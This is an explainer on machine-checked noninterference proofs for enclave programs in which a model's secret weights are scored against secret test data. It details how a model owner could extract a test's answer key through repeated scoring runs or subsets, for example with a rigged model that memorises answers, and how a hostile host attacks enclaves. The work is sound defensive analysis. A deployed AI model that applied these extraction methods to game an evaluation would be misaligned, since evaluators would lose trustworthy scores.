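# Noninterference proofs for enclave programs that handle secret model weights and test data

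## What a noninterference proof says about an enclave program

A noninterference proof shows mathematically that an observer of a program sees the same thing whatever the program's secret inputs are. An enclave is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. Researchers combine the two when parties who do not trust each other want a result that depends on both their secrets.

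Testing an AI model is one such case. The company that trained the model does not want to share its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. An outside evaluator does not want to share the test, because the company might train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the score would then mean little. With an enclave, each party sends in its secret, a program inside computes the score, and only the score should come out. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial run of this by the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, using a public model and a public dataset. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation that used a proprietary Gemini model and unpublished prompts.

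In a small version of the arrangement, the model owner holds secret weights W, and the evaluator holds a secret test T of 1,000 four-option questions plus the answer key. The program in the enclave loads both, has the model answer every question, counts the correct answers, and sends that one number to both parties. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system. Its enclave ran a compressed Llama 3.1 model on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, and its design releases a single aggregated result.

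### Enclaves, measurements and attestation

Intel's SGX isolates a single process. Later designs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Either way, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so an administrator who reads the machine's RAM gets ciphertext. Everything on the machine outside the enclave is the host, and security arguments assume it is hostile.

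Isolation protects little if the host can choose what goes into the enclave, so the hardware also takes a *measurement*, which is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the enclave's initial contents that changes if any byte of them changes. *Moat* (Sinha, Rajamani and colleagues, 2015) describes how this works on SGX. One instruction reserves the protected memory, another copies in a page of code or data, a third adds that page to the running hash, and a fourth freezes the enclave and its hash. In a virtual-machine enclave, each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, is hashed by the layer before it starts.

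*Attestation* is how a remote party gets hold of the measurement. The chip signs a report containing the hash, with a key that traces back to a certificate from the manufacturer. The evaluator then makes the checks that Trask and colleagues list before sending anything:

- The signature chain leads to the manufacturer.
- The report contains a random number that the evaluator has just supplied, so nobody is replaying an old report.
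- The hash equals the one the evaluator expects for the agreed program.

The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated at startup. The evaluator encrypts T to that key so that only the measured program can decrypt it.

If every check passes, the evaluator knows which program will receive T, but not whether that program will copy T to the model owner. Trask and colleagues warn that an enclave running code the outside party has no reason to trust might copy out all of a user's data. For the weights, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) requires that the model owner be able to audit the path the weights take through the program, as well as confirm which program it is.

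The leak can be accidental. Sinha and colleagues describe an enclave program that stores a bank's one-time-password secret. The program encrypts the secret correctly and copies the ciphertext to ordinary memory so that the host can save it to disk. But it reads the length of the copy from a variable that is also in ordinary memory. If the host raises that length, the copy runs past the end of the ciphertext and includes the enclave's stack, which holds the key that encrypted the secret. The hardware works as designed and the attestation report is accurate throughout.

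Encryption does not fix this kind of fault. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that encryption protects data on the way to a program but gives no assurance about what the program does after decrypting it. The evaluator needs a statement about the program's behaviour.

### The definition

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the original one. They modelled a computer as a machine that several users share. Each user issues commands, each command changes the machine's state, and each user sees some output that depends on the state. Write w for a history of commands, view(u, w) for what user u sees after that history, and purge(G, w) for the same history with every command from the group G struck out. Group G does not interfere with group H if, for every history w and every user u in H,

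view(u, w) = view(u, purge(G, w)).

A group of users G does not interfere with another group H if deleting everything G did would change nothing that H can see. SRI, where Goguen and Meseguer worked, says this idea underpins military multilevel security, in which users with secret clearance share a machine with users who have none.

An enclave program takes its secrets as data, not as commands, so the usual modern form varies the data. Sabelfeld and Myers put it this way: an attacker cannot observe any difference between two executions that differ only in their confidential input. Which input counts as confidential depends on who is looking, and the scoring program has three observers:

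- **The model owner** knows W. For every W, and any two tests T and T′, the model owner's view of the run on (W, T) must equal its view of the run on (W, T′).
- **The evaluator** knows T. For every T, and any two sets of weights W and W′, the evaluator's view must be the same.
- **The host** knows neither, so both may vary at once. It can read the network traffic and all memory outside the enclave.

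One company may fill two of these roles, for instance when the model owner also runs the data centre, and the proof then has to combine what both roles can see. The alternative secrets should be the same size as the originals, since an encrypted upload reveals its length.

Besides observing the program, the host can interrupt it and rewrite ordinary memory, as in the one-time-password leak. Sinha and colleagues therefore compare two runs with different secrets but the same host actions, and require the host's observations to be the same. They exclude memory-access patterns and timing from those observations. Any noninterference theorem is relative to a list of observations, so a program that satisfies their definition may fail one that includes timing.

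### Why one run is never enough

Here are two programs that each leak something about question 1 to the model owner. This one leaks by assignment:

```
a = answer_key[1]
out = a
send_to_model_owner(out)
```

This one leaks by branching:

```
out = 0
if answer_key[1] == "C": out = 1
send_to_model_owner(out)
```

If the correct answer is C, the assigning program sends "C" and the branching program sends 1. If the answer is D, they send "D" and 0. The messages differ although only the secret changed, so both programs violate noninterference. The branching program never copies the answer. When the answer is D, the assignment inside the `if` does not execute, but the model owner still learns from the 0 that the answer is not C. A monitor that watched this run for secret data moving into public variables would flag nothing.

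When the assigning program sends "C", it produces the same message as a harmless program that always sends "C" without reading the key. The difference appears only when someone changes the key and runs both programs again.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) builds a general theory on this observation. A rule such as "never write to the network after reading a file" is a property of single runs, and a monitor can catch a run that breaks it. Whether noninterference permits a given run depends on which other runs the system has. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on whole sets of runs hyperproperties, and *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the logics developed for them. Noninterference in the form above is a two-run property, meaning that a counterexample to it is a pair of runs.

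Testers can compare pairs of runs, but while one pair can prove that a program leaks, pairs that show no leak can't prove that it is safe. A key of 1,000 four-option answers can take 4^1000 values, about 10^602, and the questions and weights can vary too. A programmer paid by the model owner could also write code that scores correctly unless the weights file begins with a particular 16 bytes, in which case it sends out the questions. Random weights would trigger this about once in 3 × 10^38 tries.

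A proof can cover all pairs of runs at once. One way is to write the program twice in a row, rename every variable in the second copy, and prove that if the public inputs of the two copies agree at the start, their public outputs agree at the end. Ordinary tools can handle this because it is a property of single runs of the doubled program. For the assigning program, the proof would have to show that answer_key[1] equals answer_key′[1] for two arbitrary keys, which is false, so the attempt fails, as it should. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this reduction to single runs works for any property that can be refuted with a fixed number of runs.

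A definition of noninterference that considers only the set of possible outputs can fail when a scheduler or compiler settles choices the system leaves open. Suppose a system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily each time. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it looks safe. But that description allows an implementation that always outputs the secret bit, which leaks it completely. The stricter definition, which requires every pair of runs to look alike, avoids this problem because settling the choices only removes runs, and removing runs can't create a pair that differs.

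### What "machine-checked" means, and what the proof is about

For a machine-checked proof, the author writes the theorem and the argument in a formal language. A small program called a proof checker, such as the kernel of Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, accepts the argument only if each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, regardless of who or what wrote it. The reader still has to read the theorem itself, including the definition of each observer's view, because the checker will also accept a correct proof of a useless theorem.

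Some tools are more automatic but require trusting more software. *Moat*, a verifier by Sinha and colleagues, translates an enclave's binary code into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, which either finds the formula valid or returns a run that leaks. Because no small checker then verifies the solver's result, the translator and the solver are both part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the result to hold in practice.

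The subject of the proof matters as much as the checking. Sinha and colleagues distinguish attacks on the application, on the infrastructure and on the protocol, and each calls for a proof of its own:

| Proof about | What it establishes for the scoring program | What Sinha and colleagues did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program | The code does not write anything that depends on a secret to memory the host can read, apart from declared outputs | Checked enclave binaries with *Moat* |
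| The platform | The host cannot affect the enclave except by changing the ordinary memory it reads | Proved this for a formal model of the SGX instructions |
| The messages | Nobody can pose as the enclave, or read or replay what the parties send it | Used ProVerif, an existing protocol verifier |

None of these proofs is sufficient alone. Even if the scoring program is perfect, the host can decrypt T if the evaluator accepts a public key that came from the host. The proofs also depend on each other. *Moat* treats the output of an encryption routine as secret whenever its input is secret, so by itself it would reject a program that sends out ciphertext. Sinha and colleagues first show with *Moat* that the key never leaves the enclave, give that fact to ProVerif as an assumption, and then use ProVerif's result to mark the ciphertext as safe to release. They trust the processor and the encryption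 library to behave as documented.

### Why the strict definition fails for a useful test

Even a scoring program with no bugs fails the model owner's condition. If W stays fixed and one letter of the answer key changes on a question the model had answered correctly, the count drops by one. The model owner then sees a different number, which violates noninterference. The evaluator's condition fails in the same way when the weights change, though a program that always reported 500 would satisfy both conditions.

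Strict noninterference also rules out operations outside AI testing. The university course talk *Information-flow Security* gives two examples. Checking a password violates it because whether the login succeeds depends on the stored password, and sending encrypted data violates it because the ciphertext depends on the plaintext. So the host's condition also fails, at the level of raw bytes, as soon as the enclave sends anyone an encrypted score.

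The rule needs an exception for the scoring program, and the exception should state precisely what the program may reveal. Goguen and Meseguer made a similar argument in 1982, when designers let certain "trusted processes" violate a system's overall policy. They thought it unnecessarily dangerous to place no limits on what such a process could do. For the scoring program, the weakened definition requires the model owner's view to be the same for any two tests *on which W gets the same score*. The score has 1,001 possible values, so one run reveals at most about ten bits.

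The weaker statement does not show whether those ten bits are harmless. A model owner who submits a model that always answers A learns how many of the 1,000 correct answers are A, and the theorem still holds. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly set aside what people can infer from information they are allowed to have. The parties have to judge the risk of such inferences themselves when they decide what to release and how often.

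The work starts with a release policy, in which the parties write down exactly what each of them may learn. They then specify what the host can see and do, and what they assume about the hardware. They need all of this before they can prove a theorem about the code, first by tracking secrets through its assignments and branches, then by showing that it releases only the declared count. The software that runs a large model is far bigger than a scoring loop, so the practical choice for now is often to confine it behind a small checked interface. Memory-access patterns and timing need separate treatment. Attempts to extend proofs to whole inference engines come next, and the last step is to check that the theorem is about the binary whose hash appears in the attestation report.

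## Writing down what each party may learn

Before a proof checker can verify that "only the score comes out", the parties have to define the score and agree on which facts are public.

The score must be defined without reference to the program. Here answer(W, q) is the option that a model with weights W picks on question q, and score(W, T) is the number of questions in T on which that option matches the key. If the parties instead defined the score as whatever number the program sends, a program that leaked the first four answers by sending them as a four-digit number would satisfy the theorem.

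The public facts, pub(W, T), are what anyone may know: the number of questions, the model's architecture (the number and width of its layers), and the lengths of the two uploads after padding to a standard size. The host will see most of these whatever the program does. A larger model uses more memory, for instance, so a theorem that left out the architecture would be false. But a longer list allows the host to learn more. Including the exact length of every question would make the theorem easier to prove, but the host could then learn which questions are long.

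### One formula per observer

In the formulas, obs_E(W, T) is everything the evaluator sees during a run on weights W and test data T, and obs_M and obs_H are what the model owner and the host see. Each formula compares two runs in which the host behaves the same way.

- **Evaluator.** For all T, W and W′: if pub(W, T) = pub(W′, T) and score(W, T) = score(W′, T), then obs_E(W, T) = obs_E(W′, T).
- **Model owner.** For all W, T and T′: if pub(W, T) = pub(W, T′) and score(W, T) = score(W, T′), then obs_M(W, T) = obs_M(W, T′).
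- **Host.** For all W, W′, T and T′: if pub(W, T) = pub(W′, T′), then obs_H(W, T) = obs_H(W′, T′).

The host's formula does not include the score, because the host only carries the encrypted result. Runs that score 7 and 1,000 must therefore look the same to the host. A program that encrypts the score as ordinary text breaks this rule, because "7" takes one byte and "1000" takes four, so the ciphertexts differ in length.

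Sabelfeld and Sands's *Declassification* describes a policy of this kind as sorting secrets into groups that the observer can't tell apart. Suppose a test has three four-option questions, and so 64 possible keys, and the model always answers A. One key gives a score of 3, nine keys give 2, 27 give 1 and 27 give 0. A model owner who sees a 2 can narrow the key down to nine candidates, and the theorem guarantees that nothing else in the run narrows it further. Reporting the number of correct answers, the number of errors or the percentage sorts the keys into the same groups, so all three are the same policy.

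### When the host works with one of the parties

If the model owner also runs the data centre, it sees the pair (obs_M, obs_H), and the proof has to show that this pair is the same for any two tests with the same public facts and the same score. This follows from the separate theorems for the model owner and the host if obs_M and obs_H are fixed functions of W and T.

Once a program uses random numbers, the parties' joint view needs its own proof, because two views can each be independent of a secret and still reveal it when combined. Let b be a secret bit, and suppose the program flips a fair coin r, sends r to the model owner, and sends the host 1 if r and b differ and 0 if they match. Each of them sees a fair coin flip whatever b is, but together they can compute b.

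A host that colludes with the model owner also has the owner's decryption keys, so the joint view includes messages to the owner in plaintext. The host can also use what it knows about W to choose when to interrupt the enclave. The joint theorem is easier to prove in one respect, because the pair may learn the score. A final message whose length depends on the score violates the host's own formula but satisfies the joint one. When the evaluator runs the hardware, the same reasoning applies with W and T swapped.

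### What, who, where and when

The formulas limit what information is released, but not who can influence the release, which part of the program performs it, or when it happens. Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by these four aspects and warn against addressing only one. In their example, a shop may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits needs only four purchases to collect a 16-digit number.

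| Question | Clause in the scoring policy | Possible leak without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What | The number of correct answers out of 1,000 | The program sends a right/wrong mark for each question |
| Who | The evaluator fixes the questions, and both parties approve the run | The model owner asks for a score on question 1 alone |
| Where | Only the release routine sends anything derived from W or T | A debugging log sends the score before any check |
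| When | After the last answer, and at most five times | A running score after each question reveals every result |

Declassification is the step at which a program deliberately makes a secret-dependent value public. To limit who controls this step, Sabelfeld and Sands describe a condition called robust declassification, under which an attacker who can change parts of the system must learn no more than one who only watches. A scoring program that let the model owner edit the list of questions would fail this condition.

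Menz, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification*, use locks on secret data to specify where in a program it may be released. In their example, the public may see anything derived from an accepted conference paper only inside a part of the program that opens a lock named "published". Their definition compares two runs and stops requiring them to look alike once a release that matters has occurred. It is compositional, meaning that secure parts always combine into a secure program. Earlier definitions lacked this property for programs that pass functions around. A stored function does nothing until it is called, so those definitions counted it as secure even if calling it copies a secret to a public variable. With a compositional definition, the developers of a text-processing library could prove it secure once and reuse the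 proof in every enclave program that includes it.

However, a lock does not limit what code may send while the lock is open. If T has a lock named "scored", opening it lets code send the count but also T itself, so the scoring program needs a "what" condition as well.

In *Assume but Verify*, Murray, Tiwari and colleagues (2023) write each policy as a condition followed by what the program may release when that condition holds. One of their policies allows a program to publish the average of its secret inputs once it has received at least six. The policy is written separately from the code, and a verifier checks each release in the code against it.

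In *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy*, Ching and Zhang (2026) let the secrecy of data change while a program runs. For example, auction bids stay secret until the program signals that bidding is over. Their type system extends Rust and checks at compile time that no output comes too early. They used it on a conference management system and the voting system Civitas. When data becomes secret again, a *persistent* policy lets the program repeat what it has already released, but a *transient* policy does not. If the scoring enclave makes the test data secret again after sending the result, and the model owner's connection drops, only a persistent policy lets the enclave resend the result.

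### Three definitions of a safe release

The formulas for the evaluator and the model owner are instances of *delimited release*, which Sabelfeld and Myers define in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*. Under delimited release, a program has a list of expressions it may release. If two starting states agree on the public data and on the value of every listed expression, the program must produce the same public results from both.

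In the original version, the list consists of the expressions the programmer marked in the code, though Sabelfeld and Myers mention that a separate interface could hold it. Parties who do not trust each other need the list kept separate, because otherwise the programmer could widen the policy by marking the answer key.

Delimited release evaluates the listed expressions on the starting state, so it catches *laundering*, in which a program feeds an unexpected value into a legitimate release. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a program that may publish an average salary and first overwrites every salary with one employee's. Here is the equivalent for the scoring program, where correct[i] is 1 if the model got question i right:

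```
for i in 2..1000: correct[i] = correct[1]
release(sum(correct))
```

This program sends 0 or 1,000 depending on question 1. Two tests with the same score can differ on question 1, so the program violates delimited release.

Delimited release does not restrict the route by which a permitted value leaves. In the next program, which follows an example in Askarov and Sabelfeld (2007), in *Gradual Release*, the variable s holds the true score:

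```
saved = s
s = 0
release(s)
s = saved
send(s)
```

Suppose a program's release routine sends a 0, and then an ordinary network call sends the score. The program satisfies delimited release because its output depends only on the score. But the score bypasses the release routine and any steps it performs, such as counting runs or checking for approval.

Askarov and Sabelfeld's own condition, *gradual release*, rules this out. They define an observer's knowledge as the set of starting secrets that could have produced everything the observer has seen so far. The set shrinks as the observer learns more. If K_i is the set after the i-th public event, gradual release requires K_i = K_(i−1) for every event that is not a marked release. In the program above, K shrinks at `send(s)`, which is not marked as a release.

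*A New Enforcement on Declassification with Reachability Analysis* (Sun, Tang and Chen, 2011) gives a related condition on pairs of runs. The condition assumes that both runs release the same values, so a tool can check it by analyzing the program joined to a copy of itself.

Gradual release puts no limit on what a marked release reveals. A program that calls `release(answer_key)` satisfies it, and so does the program that overwrites the results. *VERONICA* (2020), a method for proving concurrent programs secure, has a similar condition and gives a subtler example. Suppose a program may reveal a person's day and month of birth but not the year. It outputs the day if the person was born after 2000 and the month otherwise. Both outputs are permitted releases, but an output of 25 must be a day, so it reveals that the person was born after 2000. Askarov and Sabelfeld's type system rejects programs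 like this because it forbids a release inside a branch that depends on a secret.

*Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*, by Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, defines conditioned gradual release, which adds limits on what a program may release and when. Each marked release needs a policy entry with a condition and a list of expressions. The condition must be true at the moment of release, and the observer must learn no more than it could from the values of the listed expressions. Calling `release(answer_key)` under an entry that lists only the score violates the second requirement.

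| Program | Delimited release | Gradual release | Conditioned gradual release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releases the score | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Sends the score by an ordinary call | Satisfies | Violates | Violates |
| Releases the whole answer key | Violates | Satisfies | Violates |
| Overwrites the results, then releases the sum | Violates | Satisfies | Violates |

The table assumes that the policy lists score(W, T) and that the program never modifies W or T. Banerjee and colleagues evaluate the listed expressions at the moment of release, so if the policy listed sum(correct) instead, the overwriting program would satisfy their condition. They prevent this with a separate rule against assigning to any secret variable that a policy mentions. *Localized Delimited Release*, by Askarov and Sabelfeld, also combines "what" with "where".

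The scoring program needs both a formula for each observer and a condition on each release point. The formulas are easier for a model owner or evaluator to read because they involve only inputs and outputs. The conditions are necessary if the policy contains a run limit or an approval step.

### Ciphertexts, endless loops and random sampling

All of these definitions require two runs to look the same, but runs can differ without a leak. The most common cause is encryption, which strict noninterference forbids. *Cryptographically-Masked Flows*, by Askarov, Hedin and Sabelfeld, extends the definition to allow encryption when the key is secret and the algorithm is strong enough.

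Sabelfeld and Sands show why adding the ciphertext to the list of permitted releases fails. Under a fixed key, two different tests never have the same ciphertext, so the definition has no pairs of different tests left to compare. A program that sends T unencrypted then satisfies it.

One sound approach is to idealise encryption, so that the host's view records only the length of each ciphertext and which ciphertexts are identical. Two runs can then have exactly equal views again. If the view did not record which ciphertexts are identical, the proof could accept a program that sends a ciphertext and then either resends it or encrypts the message afresh, depending on a secret bit. The host would learn the bit by comparing the two ciphertexts. A separate argument has to show that the real encryption scheme behaves like the ideal one.

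The other approach replaces the equals sign in the host's formula with *computational indistinguishability*. The two views are now random quantities. For every efficient algorithm D that outputs 0 or 1, the difference between the probabilities that D outputs 1 on each view must shrink faster than 1/n^c for every constant c as the key length n grows. This matches what cryptographers prove about real schemes, but it makes the proof about the program harder because the proof has to track probabilities and running times.

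Either way, the theorem holds only for observers without the enclave's private key. In their work on gradual release, Askarov and Sabelfeld show that declassifying a value amounts to encrypting it under a fresh key and immediately publishing that key. So if the enclave's private key leaks a year later, the leak is also a release, and a host that kept the uploads can read T.

A second difficulty is that a program can leak by failing to finish. Many definitions, including delimited and gradual release, ignore runs that never end. That might seem to cost one bit at most, but a program that sends progress messages can reveal more:

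```
for guess in all_possible_keys:
    if guess == answer_key: loop_forever()
    send_to_model_owner("still working")
```

Every message is the same, but the model owner can count how many arrive before the program goes silent. Askarov's *Policies and Mechanisms for Securing Information Release* shows that when a definition ignores runs that never end, an attacker can do no better than this kind of brute force, which is infeasible against a long random secret. But a test consists of many short secrets. Guessing the full answer key would take up to 4^1000 messages, while a version of the program that tries only the first ten answers reveals all ten in at most about a million messages.

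Banerjee and colleagues treat termination as observable and forbid loops whose condition depends on a secret. The scoring program can meet this requirement because it has a fixed number of questions and can cap the length of each answer. Crashes need the same care, because the host can see the program stop if an odd answer from the model crashes it. The host can also observe how long a run takes, and hiding that requires different techniques.

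Random sampling is a third difficulty. A model that samples its answers may score 700 on one run and 704 on the next with the same W and T. The simplest solution is to treat the random numbers as another input R, write score(W, T, R), and compare runs that use the same R. R can be public. The random numbers used to generate the encryption keys must stay secret, and using the same ones in both runs would make the test too strict, because a ciphertext then depends on its plaintext. Sabelfeld and Sands also mention approximate noninterference, which accepts a system if the attacker's chance of telling two secrets apart stays below a small constant.

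### Free-text outputs

Some evaluations need the model's written answers, so they can't use a release function as simple as the score. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), each token carries up to 16.6 bits. A thousand answers of 200 tokens each could carry 3.3 million bits, about 330,000 times as much as the score.

The right policy depends on who receives the model's answers. If only the evaluator does, the policy can release the answers in full. The theorem would then guarantee that the evaluator learns nothing about W beyond what the answers reveal, which is roughly what an ordinary customer learns. A policy that releases the answers to the model owner gives the test data almost no protection, because answers tend to repeat or paraphrase the questions.

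Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, address the harder case, in which the text goes to someone who must not learn the input. In one example, Alice supplies a passage on Old English dialects and marks a few names in it as sensitive. Other parties may ask which language a body of writing came from, and they should get "Latin" without the names. Running the model inside an enclave does not prevent leaks through its answers, so Duddu and He train the model to resist attempts to extract the names and add a monitor that rewrites suspicious outputs. In their tests, little leaked, either word for word or in paraphrase, and performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points.

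Those results come from tests, including attacks that adapted to the defence. Unlike a noninterference theorem, the tests don't cover every possible question. A proof could show that every output passes through the monitor, but not that the monitor catches every leak.

For many tests, a second model inside the enclave can avoid the problem by grading the written answers, so that the program releases only the number accepted. The release function is then a count again. The theorem doesn't depend on how well the grader works, but a poor grader makes the score less useful.

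### Counting what repeated runs reveal

The score has 1,001 possible values, so one run reveals at most log2(1001) ≈ 9.97 bits. The answer key holds 2,000 bits, two for each question. After n runs there are at most 1001^n possible score sequences, and a model owner needs at least 4^1000, one for each possible key, to be sure of identifying the key. That takes at least 201 runs (n ≥ 2,000/log2(1001) ≈ 200.7), even if the model owner picks each new set of weights after seeing the earlier scores.

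A simpler attack takes longer. The model owner submits a model that answers A to everything and notes the score, then changes the model's answer to question 1 to B. If the score rises, the key is B, and if it falls, the key is A. If the score stays the same, one more run with C shows whether the key is C or D. The owner repeats this for each question, which takes at most 2,001 runs, or about 1,500 on average if the four letters are equally common.

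The attacking model only has to tell the questions apart, by their numbers or by some feature of the text, and does not need to understand them. If it has memorised the right letter for each one, it will score 1,000, although its owner has never read a question.

Extracting the whole answer key with certainty takes at least 201 runs. A lucky guess can recover it sooner, since a score of 1,000 confirms every answer at once. Typical runs reveal less than the maximum. Blind guessing against a random key usually scores near 250, so the first run reveals only about 5.8 bits.

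The choice of what to release changes the limit a great deal:

| Released per run | Maximum bits | Minimum runs to be sure of the whole key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass or fail | 1 | 2,000 |
| Score to the nearest 50 | 4.4 | 456 |
| Exact score | 9.97 | 201 |
| Ten subject scores, 100 questions each | 66.6 | 31 |
| Right or wrong for each question | 1,000 | 3 |

The last row follows from the attack, in which the model owner submits all A, then all B, then all C, and whatever remains is D.

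None of these attacks violates the theorem. For n runs on the same test, the model owner's formula requires that, for all W_1, …, W_n, T and T′ with the same public facts, if score(W_i, T) = score(W_i, T′) for every i, then the model owner sees the same thing in all n runs with T as with T′. Once the scores alone determine T, no two different tests satisfy the premise, so the theorem is true but does not protect the test.

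Other policies have the same problem. Sabelfeld and Myers consider an electronic wallet that reveals only whether the balance covers a price. A program that extracts the balance bit by bit, subtracting from it and testing again in a loop, violates delimited release. But a shop can learn the balance by trying different prices in separate sessions, none of which violates delimited release. Banerjee and colleagues note that repeated purchases could reveal the whole balance, and leave a full treatment of sessions to later work. Under the averaging policy of Murray and colleagues, an observer who sees the average after six inputs and again after seven can work out the seventh, to within rounding.

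Letting one party choose subsets of the test is dangerous because the score on all 1,000 questions minus the score on 999 of them gives the result on the missing question. A model rigged to answer correctly only when a question mentions anthrax can also create a subset, since its score roughly counts those questions.

The most direct remedy is to limit the number of runs. Five runs carry at most 49.8 bits, enough to determine only 24 answers with certainty. Coarser scores also help, but less than one would expect from the table if the attacker is careful. If the model owner finds a model whose exact score is just below a rounding boundary, one extra correct answer changes the reported score, so each run can test a single answer almost as well as it could with exact scores.

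A more flexible option is to track what each party could have learned. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* describes a system that models a querier's beliefs about the secret as a probability distribution and refuses queries that would reveal too much. The decision to refuse must not depend on the true answer, or the refusal would itself leak information. Murray and colleagues showed that a verifier can handle this kind of limit by proving that a location service, which adds random noise to the positions it reports, never exceeds its privacy budget.

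These limits matter much more for the test data than for the weights. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds 128 billion bits, so copying it through exact scores would take about 13 billion runs. The model owner has more reason to worry about what a few scores reveal about the model's abilities, but the test is meant to reveal those.

Somebody also has to count the runs. If the evaluator uploads T for each run, it can count the runs itself and stop after five. But if the enclave keeps an encrypted copy of T and its own run counter on disk, the host can restart the enclave from an older copy of the disk, on which the counter still reads zero.

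## Modelling the hostile host and the platform underneath

Besides rolling back a disk, the host can decide when an enclave runs and pause it between any two instructions, because the host includes the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines). It controls the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical memory locations. It also carries every message in and out of the enclave and can start enclaves of its own. The formulas in the release policy compare two runs in which the host behaves the same way, so a proof needs a precise list of what the host can do and see.

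The program proof can assume a simple host that only reads and writes memory outside the enclave, as long as a platform proof shows that the real host has no more power than that.

### The havocing host

In their work on *Moat*, Sinha and colleagues start from a general attacker on Intel's SGX that has five moves:

- write anything to any memory outside the enclave
- change the page tables
- put any values in the processor's registers while the enclave is paused
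- interrupt the enclave
- run any SGX instruction with any arguments, including those that create and enter other enclaves

The attacker may make any number of these moves between two consecutive steps of the enclave program, and it reads all memory outside the enclave after each step.

An automated verifier can't directly model an attacker that makes any number of moves, because it turns the program into one logical formula and needs a program of fixed length. Capping the attacker at ten moves would miss attacks that need eleven, so Sinha and colleagues looked for a simpler attacker that is at least as powerful.

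"Moat: Verifying Confidentiality of Enclave Programs" first models a host that only watches the enclave. It uses the Boogie verifier to check whether the enclave passes through the same states with and without interference, and Boogie returns two counterexamples. In one, the enclave reads ordinary memory that the host has changed. In the other, it reads its own save area, where the processor stores the registers during an interrupt, so the value depends on when the host last interrupted it. The paper bans reads of the save area, which none of its case studies needed. It can't ban reads of ordinary memory, since an enclave receives all its input that way.

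The attacker they settled on has a single move. In verification tools, "havoc x" means "give x an arbitrary value", and a proof must then work for every value. The *havocing* host replaces everything in ordinary memory with arbitrary values before every step of the enclave program. Suppose the scoring program loads the encrypted test, and the host supplies its length:

```
havoc ordinary_memory
n = ordinary_memory.length
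havoc ordinary_memory
if n > MAX: stop
havoc ordinary_memory
copy n bytes from ordinary_memory.upload to buffer
```

This code is safe because it reads the length once and keeps its own copy. If the last line read `ordinary_memory.length` again, the verifier would have to allow for a value that changed after the check, and would report that the line could overrun the buffer. However unlikely such a change is by chance, a host that can pause the enclave between the check and the second read can make it happen every time.

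Sinha and colleagues prove that for every enclave program, starting state and run against the general attacker, there is a run against the havocing host in which the enclave's memory, registers and page records are the same at every step. A proof that covers all runs, or all pairs of runs, against the havocing host therefore covers the general attacker too.

The main part of the argument shows that any of the five moves, followed by a havoc, affects the enclave no more than the havoc alone. Boogie checked this by induction, taking one step from each of two states that look the same to the enclave and showing that the results still look the same. Interrupts and register changes have no lasting effect because the processor restores the enclave's registers when it resumes. Changing the page tables fails because on every access the processor checks that the physical page belongs to this enclave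 and is still at the address recorded at launch. If the check fails, the enclave makes no progress. Other enclaves can influence this one only through ordinary memory, which the host havocs anyway. The rest is easy, since many havocs in a row have the same effect as one.

The definition of confidentiality compares two runs with identical host moves, but it also covers a real host, which picks each move after seeing what the enclave has just written. Suppose such a host could tell two answer keys apart. Until the two runs first look different, the host has seen the same things in both and so has made the same moves. Identical moves would then have produced a visible difference, which the definition forbids.

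The theorem applies only if the launch measures every page, since the host could alter an unmeasured page without changing the hash. The enclave must also have a single thread, and the SGX instructions must behave as they do in the model, which Sinha and colleagues wrote from Intel's public documentation.

The biggest gap in the model is that the host can cause a page fault but not observe it. A real host can remove a page from the page tables, and when the enclave next touches that page, the processor reports a fault to the operating system. The model leaves this report out because it reveals only which page the enclave touched, and Sinha and colleagues exclude memory-access patterns. If the scoring program looked up each answer in a table spread over several pages, a real host could learn something about the answers from these faults, and the theorem would still hold.

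### What the platform has to guarantee

Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, describe what an enclave platform does without relying on the details of any one chip. They define a Trusted Abstract Platform, an idealised machine with operations to launch, enter, pause, resume, exit and destroy enclaves, attest to them, and access memory. They then state what a remote user should want from it.

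Let ⟦e⟧ be the set of runs that the enclave program e can have when outsiders influence nothing but its inputs. The platform provides *secure remote execution* if every run of e on it belongs to ⟦e⟧, and if an attacker sees no more of the run than a declared function, obs. Three properties together imply this:

- **Secure measurement.** Two enclaves have the same measurement exactly when they start in the same state. Enclaves that start in the same state and get the same inputs run identically.
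- **Integrity.** Take two runs of the same enclave with the same inputs but different attacker moves. The enclave's state and outputs are the same at every step.
- **Confidentiality.** Take two runs, possibly of different enclaves, in which the attacker starts in the same state and makes the same moves. If obs agrees after every enclave step, the attacker's own state agrees at every step.

For the scoring program, integrity means the program proof only has to consider the host's changes to ordinary memory. The proof must then show that obs is the same for any two tests with the same public facts, with encryption idealised as in the release policy. Platform confidentiality extends this result to the host's memory, registers and enclaves. This property does not protect the answer key if the program writes the key to ordinary memory, because the key is then part of obs.

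For measurement to be secure, the launch operation must refuse an enclave in which two private addresses map to the same physical location. Otherwise, the host could build two enclaves that have the same hash but behave differently. For example, suppose the scoring program has two empty buffers, one for the answer key and one for the outgoing message. If the host made them share a location, the contents at launch would match the honest version, but loading the key would fill both buffers.

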